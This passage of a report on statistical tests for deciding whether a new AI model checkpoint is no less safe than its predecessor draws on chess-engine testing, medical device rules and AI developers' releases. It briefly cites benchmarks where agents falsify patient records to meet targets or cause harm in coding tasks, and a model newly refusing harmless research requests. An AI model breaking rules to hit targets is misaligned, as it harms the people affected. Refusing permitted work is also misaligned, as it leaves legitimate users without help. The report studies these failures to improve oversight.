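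Another gap is the lack of a study that combines rare failures, early stopping and a chain of releases. Kim's study includes early stopping but uses normal data and a single decision. Feng and colleagues' 2019 study has interim looks and a long chain, but its error rates are around 20% to 30%, so each test collects many more informative results than it would at a 2% flip rate. A developer could fill part of this gap by randomly drawing whole groups of related prompts from the stored results of earlier checkpoints and running the planned test on each simulated set. The simulations would then reflect real clustering and grader behavior, but only for the kinds of change that earlier checkpoints contained.

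## Experiments on language models

No published study appears to have used an indifference-zone sequential test to compare successive checkpoints of a real model on safety evaluations. Researchers have tried most parts of the procedure separately, though often on accuracy instead of safety. Their experiments show how often real models' answers flip and how much testing early stopping saves. They show less about error rates, because researchers can count wrong decisions on real models only in special cases, such as comparing a model with itself, where every alarm is false, or with a deliberately damaged copy.

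### How often real models flip

Kübler and colleagues measured how often a model's answers flipped between right and wrong on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total. They mainly tested Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model. They first repeated the same run, switched the serving software, used one chip instead of eight, and moved to a different type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, though in theory none of these changes should affect the answers. They then tested quantized versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. With 8-bit numbers, 4.5% to 9.0% of answers flipped, depending on the method.

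Safety outcomes can be just as unstable. *SafeStart* (2026) examines a way to speed up models that use only some of their components for each word. As a control, the original models answered the same 472 harmful requests four more times in shuffled order. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful responses changed by up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 requests. A net change of 13 requires at least 13 flips, so at least 2.75% of the outcomes in that comparison flipped even though the model was unchanged. Kadadekar's corrected estimate for a change of batching was 0.16%, so this background rate seems to depend heavily on the model, the prompts and the grader. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also found that random safety failures persisted under conservative settings.

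Two studies provide flip rates between successive model releases. *RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 prompts about biological research to three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, five times each, and recorded refusals. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) gave coding agents tasks in which they could cause harm, and counted a task as compromised if harm occurred in any of four runs.

| Change | Outcome | Flip rate | Source |
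|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | Correct answer | 1.3% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Same model, other software or hardware | Correct answer | 2.4–2.8% | Kübler and colleagues |
| 4-bit version of the same model | Correct answer | 12.6% | Kübler and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Refusal | 0.9% | *RefusalBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 | Refusal | 16% | *RefusalBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | Compromised task | 33% | *V³AST-Bench* |
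| Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | Compromised task | 39% | *V³AST-Bench* |

The 2% in the running example is therefore plausible for a small update, but a developer can't count on it. The refusal flip rate rose almost twentyfold from one Opus update to the next. If a developer had designed Wald's test for the lower rate and the higher one occurred, the test would release a candidate at the margin nearly half the time, according to the formula for a wrong variance. This is a strong practical reason to prefer the betting test, whose limit on false releases holds at any flip rate.

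A test can finish quickly even when the flip rate is high. In the Qwen comparison, 310 tasks were compromised only with the older model and five only with the newer one. Because the flips were so one-sided, a betting test with a one-point margin would release the newer model after fewer than 20 of the 812 tasks on average, if the tasks were drawn in random order.

### Fixed-size tests for harm

Kübler and colleagues test the null hypothesis that the original and compressed models are equally accurate. If they are, a flip is equally likely to go either way, so the number of harmful flips behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. This gives an exact p-value for McNemar's comparison of paired outcomes. The test is one-sided, uses only the flips, and is run once, at the end.

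It found no significant drop after any of the four lossless changes, but it did find one when the 8B model stored its attention cache (intermediate results that the model reuses for each new word) in 8-bit form. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points (p = 0.0000169). If the two sets of answers had come from separate questions, the standard error would have been 0.44 points instead of 0.19, and the same drop would have had a p-value of about 0.04.

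Passing this test is not a certificate, because the developer releases whenever the data fail to show harm. The difference becomes clear if we apply the non-inferiority rule to the same results. The last column below adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured drop, which gives the largest drop that the data don't rule out at the 5% level:

| Version | Measured drop (points) | p-value for harm | Largest drop not ruled out (points) |
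|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, run again | −0.02 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 8B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 1.10 |
| 70B, 8-bit attention cache | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.52 |
| 70B, 8-bit integers | 0.61 | 0.00001 | 0.84 |

With a one-point margin, both versions of the larger 70B model would pass the non-inferiority test even though the harm test flags them, because they are almost certainly worse, but by less than a point. On a small evaluation, the tests disagree in the opposite direction. With 440 prompts and the flip rates of the running example, the exact harm test would fail to flag a candidate one point less safe than the incumbent about 70% of the time.

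With several benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues calculate one p-value from all the questions pooled, one from the benchmark with the clearest drop, and one by combining the benchmarks' separate p-values. They flag a model if any of the three is below 5%. This can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, but it can also detect losses that pooling misses. One 8-bit version lost only 0.11 points overall and had a pooled p-value of 0.21, but its other two p-values were both about 0.013.

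They also tested their advice to drop questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original model ten times at a low temperature on a benchmark of 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose outcome never changed. Removing these cut the benchmark almost in half, but it also removed 11% of the flips caused by the 8-bit cache and 14% of those caused by 4-bit weights. This is a worthwhile trade-off in an accuracy test, but not in a safety test, where the lost flips could include the worst new failures.

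#### Refusals and repeated attempts

*RefusalBench* applies McNemar's test to successive releases, with the null hypothesis that both versions refuse equally often. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three attempts changed from compliance to refusal and three changed back, so the test found no difference. When each prompt was scored by the majority of its five attempts, no prompt flipped. But zero flips in 141 prompts is compatible with a flip rate of up to about 2.1%, so this result doesn't rule out a one-point rise in unsafe responses.

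Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that its predecessor had answered, and answered none that its predecessor had refused. Counting each attempt separately gives 112 flips, or nearly five per prompt. Repeated attempts at the same prompt therefore almost always gave the same result, and a test that treats all 112 flips as independent greatly exaggerates the evidence. Even counted by prompt, 23 changes in one direction and none in the other are convincing enough.

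The direction of those flips matters more. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while the models had already refused every prompt with possible dangerous uses. An evaluation that scores every refusal as safe would have shown a large improvement in safety, although the models had only become less useful to legitimate researchers.

### A sequential alarm for changed behaviour

The experiments by Richter and colleagues resemble a release decision more closely because they measure harmful output and stop early. Both models answer the same prompts, and an automatic service gives each response a toxicity score between 0 and 1. The neural network that places the bets converts each score to a number, and the test multiplies its wealth by one plus the difference between the two models' numbers. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

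In the first experiments, the null hypothesis was that the two models' toxicity scores have exactly the same distribution. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small open models to remove their safety training, saving ten checkpoints of each. They tested every checkpoint 48 times, with up to 2,000 prompts per test. The test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time, and it detected more distant ones after fewer prompts. To measure false alarms, they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. Over 24 tests of up to 4,000 prompts, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

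#### Allowing a tolerance

An exact test eventually detects any difference, however harmless, so Richter and colleagues added a tolerance, ε. They define the distance between two models as the largest average difference between the models' scores that any network of the permitted kind could detect. The null hypothesis is then that this distance is at most ε. They divide the wealth by exp(ε) after every prompt to keep the bet fair. If the average difference is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1.

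Fine-tuning Llama3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks made all five versions more toxic on average. The most toxic version was trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences. It differed more from the original than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less.

The smallest tolerance was 0.0038, the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, all 24 tests of each fine-tuned version raised an alarm. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached the version's actual distance from the original, and much larger tolerances produced no alarms.

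For one version, three of 24 tests (12.5%) gave a false alarm at two of the tolerances, above the limit of 5%. This may be chance, since a true rate of 5% would produce three or more false alarms in 24 tests about 12% of the time. Some of the alarms may also have been correct, because the distance was an estimate.

#### Why this is the wrong way round for a release

The null hypothesis is that behaviour has changed by no more than the tolerance, so the 5% limit applies to false alarms about acceptable models. A release decision instead requires a limit on how often unacceptable models pass. If a developer had released every checkpoint that raised no alarm, more than a fifth of the tests on the least altered checkpoints would have ended in release, even though someone had deliberately removed their safety training. With fewer prompts the share would have been higher, because the wealth grows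 over many prompts.

The distance also does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. In another experiment, Richter and colleagues compared Llama3's translations with those of Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model. The average quality score rose from 0.168 to 0.297, and the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 examples. Such an alarm is useful to an auditor checking whether a certified model has changed, but a developer who relied on it to decide on a release would hold back a better model.

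Swapping the two hypotheses alone wouldn't turn this into a release test. To show that the distance is small, the developer would have to rule out a large difference for every permitted network at once, which a single bet can't do. The betting test in the theory section avoids this problem because it tests one quantity chosen in advance, the difference between the unsafe rates.

### How much early stopping saves

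Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, replayed stored results from a public leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images. They used Pocock's group-sequential method and stopped testing when a chosen condition held.

For a single model, testing stopped once the 95% confidence interval was narrow enough. Reaching ±2.5 points took a fifth of the benchmark, ±2 points about 30%, and ±1.5 points about half. Even all 14,400 examples narrowed the interval only to about ±1.35 points. Using 80% fewer examples therefore meant accepting an interval five points wide.

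For pairs of models, the null hypothesis was that their scores were equal. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, the sequential test distinguished the two models in 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples. Pairs that differed by more than 2 points usually needed less than 40% of the benchmark, whereas pairs within 1.2 points typically used all of it without a result. Successive checkpoints are often about that close. For close pairs, Arviv and colleagues added an equivalence margin of 2 points and stopped once the difference clearly lay inside it, which saved many examples.

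In one of Arviv and colleagues' case studies, a new model replaces the old one only if it is at least 2 points better with 95% confidence. Testing also stops when such an improvement has become unlikely. Over 100 random pairs of models, the test used 63% of the examples on average. A developer could turn it into a safety test by moving the threshold from 2 points better to 1 point worse, though the share of examples needed might change. Arviv and colleagues use a pooled variance, and if they calculate it as for independent samples, a paired test could stop sooner.

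#### Pooling evidence across categories

Dubey and Huo used paired differences to compare two pairs of older language models on a sentence-completion benchmark, which they divided into ten groups. They used up to 161 questions from each group. The null hypothesis for each group was that the candidate is no more accurate than the incumbent across all of that group's questions. They bet against each null hypothesis separately and then combined the evidence.

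In one pair, the candidate was 22.8 points more accurate, and the method found an improvement in all ten groups. In the other, the gap was 9 points, and the method found an improvement in nine groups, while testing each group separately with a Bonferroni correction found only four. Showing that at least one group had improved took only about 330 of the 1,610 questions for the first pair and 730 for the second.

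Pooling would help less with a release decision, because the developer has to show that every category is acceptable, not just that at least one is. Each category's test can then use the full 5% limit, so there is no multiple-testing correction for pooling to remove.

#### Choosing prompts with the help of earlier results

A test can also finish sooner if it concentrates on informative prompts. In *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026), a language model uses earlier comparisons to predict on which prompts people will clearly prefer one of two models. The procedure chooses those prompts more often and corrects for this by halving a prompt's effect on the wealth if it comes up twice as often as it would in the target population. As in the betting test for a release, two processes run side by side, here one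 against each model. Combined with a sorting algorithm, the procedure ranked a whole set of models with about 7% to 22% of the evaluation budget. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* uses similar processes, with a tournament to choose which models to compare next.

The correction makes this safer than dropping prompts, because every prompt can still be selected and the result still applies to the whole population. But prediction doesn't always speed up a test. In experiments on synthetic data that used earlier models' results to choose questions for a new model, random selection sometimes worked better, because wrong predictions slow the growth of evidence.

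Release decisions also differ from ranking because near-ties are their most common case. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues set ties aside as unlikely in practice when ranking models. Their null hypotheses have no margin, so the test runs for a very long time when two models are nearly equal.

### Series of accepted changes

Hamm and Zhang tested their anchors on the language model Qwen3-4B. A second copy of the model repeatedly rewrote the first one's instructions, and a rule determined whether to keep each rewrite. The instructions had to work for six kinds of puzzle, such as finding common divisors or counting animals' legs. The puzzles conflicted strongly, with 66 of 100 proposed rewrites raising the average score but lowering the score in at least one category by more than 5 points.

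Each rule was used for 50 decisions in each of 15 runs. The simplest rule kept any rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of 200 puzzles per category. The others used 100 fresh puzzles per category and required the average to rise by two standard errors of the paired difference. As before, a category counts as lost if its score falls by more than 20 points at any stage, here measured on a separate test set.

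| Rule | Runs with a lost category | Changes accepted per run | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep any measured improvement | 7 of 15 | 9.7 | 44 points |
| Require a clear gain in the average | 6 of 15 | 5.1 | 40 points |
| Also check categories against the incumbent | 0 of 15 | 4.1 | 34 points |
| Also check categories against the start | 0 of 15 | 5.2 | 37 points |
| Also check categories against the record | 0 of 15 | 3.6 | 34 points |

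A category was lost in 13 of 30 runs without an anchor, and in none of 30 with the start or record anchor. A difference that large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. As in many of the simulations, the losses were temporary, and none was still visible at the end. In one run, the first accepted rewrite raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered geometry from 29% to 8%, and later rewrites repaired the damage.

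The result supports checking every category but gives little evidence about which anchor to use. The incumbent anchor also lost nothing, because about four accepted changes per run are too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that small losses do add up comes from the simulations. Zero losses in 30 runs is also compatible with a true loss rate of nearly 10%.

Hamm and Zhang's second experiment started from instructions that already scored 78%, so few real improvements were left. A rule that accepted any measured gain let the true average fall by more than 2 points at some stage in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of its 120 accepted changes brought no true gain. Requiring a gain of one standard error prevented such falls in all 10 runs and kept almost all of the improvement. *PACE* (2026) tested a betting rule in a similar setting. Accepting every measured improvement led to 33% to 53% false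 acceptances, while the betting rule made none at any setting tried, with limits from 1% to 10% and between 20 and 80 examples. The betting rule also accepted the one real improvement each time, but that improvement was worth about 57 points, so detecting it on 20 examples doesn't show that the rule could detect a one-point change in safety.

#### Successive models and their safety

Those series changed the model's instructions but not its weights, whereas *ReSI* (2026) describes a real chain of checkpoints, each trained further to resist harmful requests. The usual condition for accepting a new checkpoint is any measured improvement over the previous one on 128 harmful requests. If fewer than 5% of those requests succeed before training, the new checkpoint must instead improve on 50 harder requests, and the success rate on the original 128 may rise by at most 2 points. Compliance with harmless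 requests may fall by at most 3 points from the first checkpoint's level.

These rules use point estimates from small samples, so a checkpoint that is truly 2 points less safe would meet the 2-point condition about half the time. The developer compares helpfulness with the first checkpoint, which stops losses from adding up, but compares safety on the 128 requests with the previous checkpoint, which lets them add up. The opposite arrangement would be more cautious for a safety evaluation.

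Developers need such checks because newer models are not reliably safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in 40 scenarios where they could reach a performance target by breaking a rule, for instance by falsifying patient records. From one generation to the next, the share of runs with serious violations fell in five model families and rose in four. These are point estimates, and 40 scenarios are too few to detect small differences. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no serious violation in 80 runs, two per scenario, yet the 95% upper limit on the share of scenarios in which it would fail was 8.8%.

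### The nearest match to the full procedure

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents after a change to their instructions, tools or underlying model. It defines a regression as a fall in the success rate of more than a margin δ, and the verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. In 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of task, the sequential test needed 78% fewer trials than a fixed-size test. Bhardwaj elsewhere expects a reduction of about 50%, so probably either the cases were easier than those assumed in the theoretical calculation or the fixed-size test was larger than necessary.

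The outcome is task success, not safety, and the null hypothesis is that no regression has occurred, so the stricter limit applies to false alarms. In Bhardwaj's planning example, with a margin of 10 points, the limit is 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed regressions. In a safety release, missing a regression means releasing a less safe checkpoint, so a developer would want to tighten the 10% limit first.

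| Study | Outcome | Evidence required | Stops early | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues | Accuracy | Harm, to reject | No | Compressed copies |
| Richter and colleagues | Toxicity | A change beyond the tolerance, to reject | Yes | Fine-tuned copies |
| Arviv and colleagues | Accuracy | A 2-point gain, to replace | Yes | Different models |
| Hamm and Zhang | Accuracy | A higher average and no large loss, to accept | No | A series of instructions |
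| *ReSI* | Unsafe responses | A measured gain or small loss, to accept | No | A series of checkpoints |
| Bhardwaj | Task success | A loss beyond the margin, to reject | Yes | Changed agents |

The missing experiment could be done with existing methods. A developer could run two checkpoints, one of them known to be less safe, on 50,000 safety prompts. At a 2% flip rate, this would estimate the true difference between them with a standard error of about 0.06 percentage points. The developer could then set the margin equal to that difference, replay the stored results in thousands of random orders, and count how often the sequential test would allow the less safe checkpoint to be released.

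## Deployed practice: chess engines, medical software and AI releases

The fullest working example of such a procedure comes from computer chess. Volunteers improve Stockfish, a free chess program, through small code changes called patches. Before the maintainers accept a patch, a testing system called Fishtest plays the patched program (the candidate) against the current one (the incumbent) on volunteers' computers until a sequential test reaches a decision.

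### One test, line by line

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. Between nearly equal opponents, a lead of one Elo point raises the expected score by about 0.14 percentage points, counting a draw as half a win.

A patch that adds code has to show a gain in strength, but a simplification, which removes code, only has to avoid a loss. Its author therefore tests it with "non-regression" bounds of −1.75 and 0.25 Elo. After each batch of games, Fishtest computes the log likelihood ratio of 0.25 Elo to −1.75 Elo. It accepts the patch if the result reaches +2.94 and rejects it at −2.94, which are Wald's cutoffs for limiting each error rate to 5%.

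The release tests described so far would set the upper bound at zero. With a bound of 0.25, a patch that leaves strength unchanged falls inside the indifference zone and passes about 90% of the time. Stockfish's guide for contributors, *Creating my first test*, warns that "even a neutral patch can fail".

In August 2025 the contributor Shawn Xu proposed a simpler version of some penalty formulas. The first test's entry in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250824-1755* (2025), an archive of Stockfish versions, reads as follows:

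| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LLR: 2.95 (−2.94, 2.94) | The log likelihood ratio has passed the upper cutoff, so Fishtest accepts the patch |
| <−1.75, 0.25> | The two strengths under comparison |
| Total: 16352 W: 4336 L: 4090 D: 7926 | The candidate won 4,336 games, lost 4,090 and drew 7,926, for a score of 50.75% |
| Ptnml(0-2): 54, 1832, 4157, 2080, 53 | The number of game pairs in which the candidate scored 0, ½, 1, 1½ and 2 points |

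Anyone can recompute the 2.95. The bounds are in normalized Elo, which is the score difference divided by the standard deviation of one game, times 347. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, this makes the expected length of a test depend only on the bounds, and not on how many games end in draws. The candidate's lead over 50% was 0.752 percentage points and the standard deviation, after allowing for pairs, was 25.7 points, so the standardized lead was 0.0292. The bounds become −1.75/347 and 0.25/347, or −0.00504 and 0.00072, with a midpoint of −0.00216. Then

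log likelihood ratio = games × gap between bounds × (lead − midpoint)
= 16,352 × 0.00576 × 0.0314 ≈ 2.95.

This is the normal version of Wald's test. Fishtest estimates the variance from the games, so the flip rate doesn't have to be known in advance. Estimating it this way is safe with thousands of informative results.

A candidate exactly at either bound would need about 160,000 games on average. Xu's patch passed after a tenth of that, partly by luck. In the second stage, each side had a minute for the game instead of ten seconds. The patch's lead shrank from 0.75 to 0.08 points, and it needed 94,014 games to pass. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* warns that strength estimates for accepted patches are biased, because a test tends to stop when the results happen to look good. A safety team that stops a test early should likewise not report the measured difference as the size of an improvement.

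Because a patch must pass both stages, one at the lower bound in each has a 0.25% chance of acceptance, while a neutral one still passes about 81% of the time. Another simplification, listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250125-1956* (2025), passed its second stage after 310,440 games, with 78,879 wins and 78,956 losses. It did very slightly worse than the incumbent, but passed because the results fit a value of 0.25 sufficiently better than −1.75.

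### Why Fishtest scores games in pairs

Fishtest starts each game from a preset opening, and many openings favour White, so the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. A lopsided opening raises the candidate's score in one game and lowers it in the other, so the effect mostly cancels in the total. Fishtest treats each pair of games as one observation. The last row of the table lists the five possible totals for a pair.

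In Xu's first test, the two results within a pair had a correlation of about −0.49. This gives a design effect of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 for clusters of two, so pairing cut the variance by about half. If Fishtest had treated the 16,352 games as independent, with the same bounds on the score, the log likelihood ratio would have been 1.52 and the test would have continued.

Pairing used to have a smaller benefit. In January 2019, Michel and Laskos (2019) found in *Fixed nodes games and the pentanomial model* that it reduced the variance by about 15%. They wondered whether the correlation came from the openings or from a tendency of closely related programs to play alike. Later in that discussion, Laskos and Michel (2019) grouped the games from about 150 tests by opening. The openings' advantages had a standard deviation of 72 Elo, close to the 73 Elo implied by the correlation, so the openings alone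 could account for it.

Testers have since moved to deliberately unbalanced openings, because strong programs draw too often from balanced ones. In 120,000 games that Pohl ran between leading programs from such openings, White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. A single game's result therefore mostly reflects which program had White, so determining which program is stronger requires a pair of games from the same opening with colors swapped.

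### Five accepted patches undone

On 31 January 2020, the maintainer Joost VandeVondele removed five patches that had each passed Fishtest. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), a regression test, which is a long match against a fixed older version, had shown a loss of strength. VandeVondele tested the removal of each patch as a simplification, and all five removals passed at both game speeds. At the slower speed, these separate tests took between 17,000 and 97,000 games, while the test of removing all five together passed after 7,829. Several small losses are easier to detect together than one at a time. After the removal, the regression test was neutral.

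Passing a non-regression test shows only that the program does about as well without the removed patch, not that the patch was harmful. The combined result is stronger evidence of harm, since the version without the patches won 1,079 games and lost 964.

In *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020), a discussion among chess programmers, one participant blamed repeated attempts at the same idea and loose bounds in the first stage. Another pointed out that most proposed patches are at best neutral, with true effects roughly normally distributed around −1 Elo with a spread of 1. The test limits a bad patch's chance of passing to 5%, but the share of accepted patches that are bad also depends on how many bad patches are proposed. If Fishtest ran a single test with bounds of 0 and 2 Elo on patches like these, about one accepted patch in eight would weaken the program, by the normal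 approximation. A second stage lowers that share. The same problem arises with checkpoints if most candidates come from training that slightly erodes safety.

The maintainers responded by tightening the bounds. Under current guidance, contributors should also not stop a standard test early, and should give up on an idea after four or five tries. Over five tries, a patch at the lower bound has a 23% chance of passing the first stage at least once, but about a 1.2% chance of passing both stages in the same attempt.

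Other removals followed mistakes in setting up the tests. One contributor had tested a patch against an old version that lacked some newer changes. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20191106-1007* (2019) records that the patch then failed a direct test against its predecessor, with 15,047 wins and 15,347 losses in 95,536 games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) records that a contributor reverted a patch in May 2026 after noticing that the two tests cited for it were of different code. A safety team could make either mistake, for example by retraining a checkpoint briefly after it has passed, and the test's error limits would not protect against it.

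### Checking for drift against a fixed version

Fishtest compares each patch with the current version, so small tolerated losses in strength can add up. Regression tests against a fixed release provide a separate check. One of these tests revealed a loss in January 2020, although the project's FAQ says that they are meant to track progress and that harmful patches are very unlikely to get through.

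It helped that the fixed version was recent, since all five patches came after the release of Stockfish 11. A loss of a few Elo is much harder to see once the program is far ahead of the fixed version. Stockfish 18, for example, is up to 46 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17. A developer could look for a recent decline by comparing successive regression results, but according to the FAQ, the error of such a difference is 2 to 3 Elo, which is more than many patches gain.

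Testing against a fixed anchor also can't reveal patches that suit only the test. According to the FAQ, patches are more likely to pass if they do well with the particular openings Fishtest uses, and they may do worse with others. A developer who reuses safety prompts risks the same overfitting.

Accepted changes can also lose their value. Xu's simplification had undone part of an earlier patch. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-0948* (2025) records that another contributor removed the rest, and that this removal passed tests requiring a gain in strength. The original patch may have passed by luck, or it may have stopped helping as the code around it changed.

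### What carries over to safety tests

A safety team could adopt most of Fishtest's rules directly: bounds fixed in advance, paired scoring, a limit on retries and a public record that lets anyone recompute the decision. Fishtest also uses a chi-squared test to find volunteers' computers whose results differ too much from the rest, and a developer could apply the same test to servers or graders.

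Fishtest's data are harder to match. In Xu's first test, 49% of game pairs ended unevenly, whereas only 2% of prompts flip in the running example. The rules of chess determine who won, but a fallible grader decides whether a response is unsafe. Fishtest's bounds in that test were only 0.15 percentage points of score apart. With bounds that close, Wald's test would need about 48,000 prompts on average in the running example, which is a lot but feasible. The grader is a greater obstacle than the number of prompts, because a bias of 0.15 points towards one checkpoint would be as large as the whole indifference zone.

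Unsafe responses also vary in severity, whereas all lost games count the same. Maintainers can undo a bad patch with little harm, but users may act on a released model's unsafe answers before it is withdrawn. These differences are a reason for a stricter limit on false releases than Fishtest's 5% per stage.

### Medical software

Manufacturers of diagnostic software may want to retrain it many times after approval. In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed that manufacturers describe planned changes in advance, including how they would make and test them. They could then make those changes without a new application each time. Feng, Emerson and Simon designed their approval policies for this setting.

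A predetermined change control plan describes the intended modifications to a device, sets out a protocol for developing and validating them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The protocol fixes the acceptance criteria beforehand, and the manufacturer may not implement a modification that fails them. The assessment compares versions of the device with and without each modification. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance in December 2024.

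The 2022 law also prevents a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for later devices. Many manufacturers obtain clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. The guidance does not set a common margin or error limit, so two manufacturers can both follow it with tests of very different strength.

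#### A retrospective test of an update gate

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested an acceptance rule on 12 clinical prediction tasks with existing patient data. The rule addresses a common fault, which is to choose the best of many updates and then judge it on the same data. It has four steps:

1. Split the labelled examples, usually 1,800, into three parts.
2. Choose the best update on two parts and measure its gain on the third. Repeat until each part has served as the test.
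3. Combine the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
4. Accept if the 5th percentile of the resampled gains is above 0.005.

For the clinical tasks, the gain is an increase in net benefit, which counts correct detections and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. The margin of 0.005 equals five additional net detections per 1,000 patients.

Sunaryono then checked each accepted update on separate data and called it a false improvement if it was no better than the old model. When the rule was to accept any measured gain, 20.0% of accepted clinical updates were false improvements, compared with none under BRIDGE. Small gains were the least reliable. Across the study's datasets, between 38% and 64% of accepted updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements.

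This measures the share of accepted updates that are bad, which Fishtest's error limits do not bound. However, the 12 tasks came from only six sources, and two national health surveys supplied four tasks each. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction excludes zero when Sunaryono treats the tasks as independent units, but not when the sources are the units. The updates were also modest, such as a new decision threshold or a different mixture of models.

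A developer would have to change two features of BRIDGE before using it for safety releases. It requires candidates to improve on the incumbent, so it would hold back nearly every candidate that is only equally safe. After accepting, it also chooses the update again using all the examples, so the deployed version may differ from the versions it tested, whereas a safety gate should release exactly the checkpoint that passed.

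### How OpenAI compares a release with its predecessor

AI developers commonly publish a new model's safety results beside those of the previous one. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes the model as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI reports separately that Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol.

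Sampling error can hardly explain that gap, which would be nearly six standard errors even with only 100 requests and no allowance for pairing. The choice of requests matters more. The OpenAI system card, which reports the model's safety tests, mentions regression testing on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. This is a good way to confirm that old faults are gone, but it favours the new model in a comparison. Suppose a tester keeps every jailbreak that worked once on the incumbent, and each one works 30% of the time on either model. In the stored results, the incumbent fails every time, while an equally safe candidate fails 30% of the time. Rerunning both models removes this bias, but the candidate still has an advantage if the jailbreaks exploit weaknesses specific to the incumbent. The cyber figures may have this problem, depending on how OpenAI assembled the requests.

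The choice of settings can also distort a comparison. Fortune (2026) quotes a note on OpenAI's announcement of Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The effort setting controls how much computation the model uses to answer. If five settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average. For a safety score, reporting the worst setting would be more cautious. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations.

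OpenAI's results for an earlier release, GPT-5.4, cover prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. Its unsafe rate was higher than GPT-5.2's in six of nine categories, lower in two and the same in one. For violence, the rate rose from 9.1% to 16.9%, a difference that would exceed 1.645 standard errors with about 100 unpaired prompts per model. For harassment, it rose from 19.0% to 21.0%, a difference that would need about 2,200 prompts per model to exceed the same threshold. A reader needs the number of prompts to tell which increases are real, and preferably also how many produced unsafe responses only from GPT-5.4 and how many only from GPT-5.2. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 although these results did not show that it was no less safe than GPT-5.2 in every category.

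### Predicting failure rates before release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compare those test results with what happened after release. At OpenAI, they took recent conversations between users and an existing model, cut each off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. A grader labelled the responses, and they used the share with a given fault as the forecast for that fault. After release, the same grader labelled the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

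The real rates also show how safety changed along a chain of models. These are unsafe responses per 100,000:

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |

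The choice of comparison model would have mattered here. GPT-5.4's harassment rate was 13% above its predecessor's but twice GPT-5's. If the developer tolerated an increase of up to 50%, GPT-5.4 would be acceptable in this category when compared with its predecessor but not when compared with GPT-5.

Some of the change comes from outside the models, since users' requests and OpenAI's instructions to the models also changed. Williams and colleagues found that for a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. This supports running both models on the same conversations instead of comparing this month's rate with last month's.

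#### How accurate the forecasts were

Simulated deployment correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The prompts chosen for earlier misbehaviour did so in 7 of the 13, about the rate expected by chance. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, simulated deployment was correct in 20 and the chosen prompts in 16.

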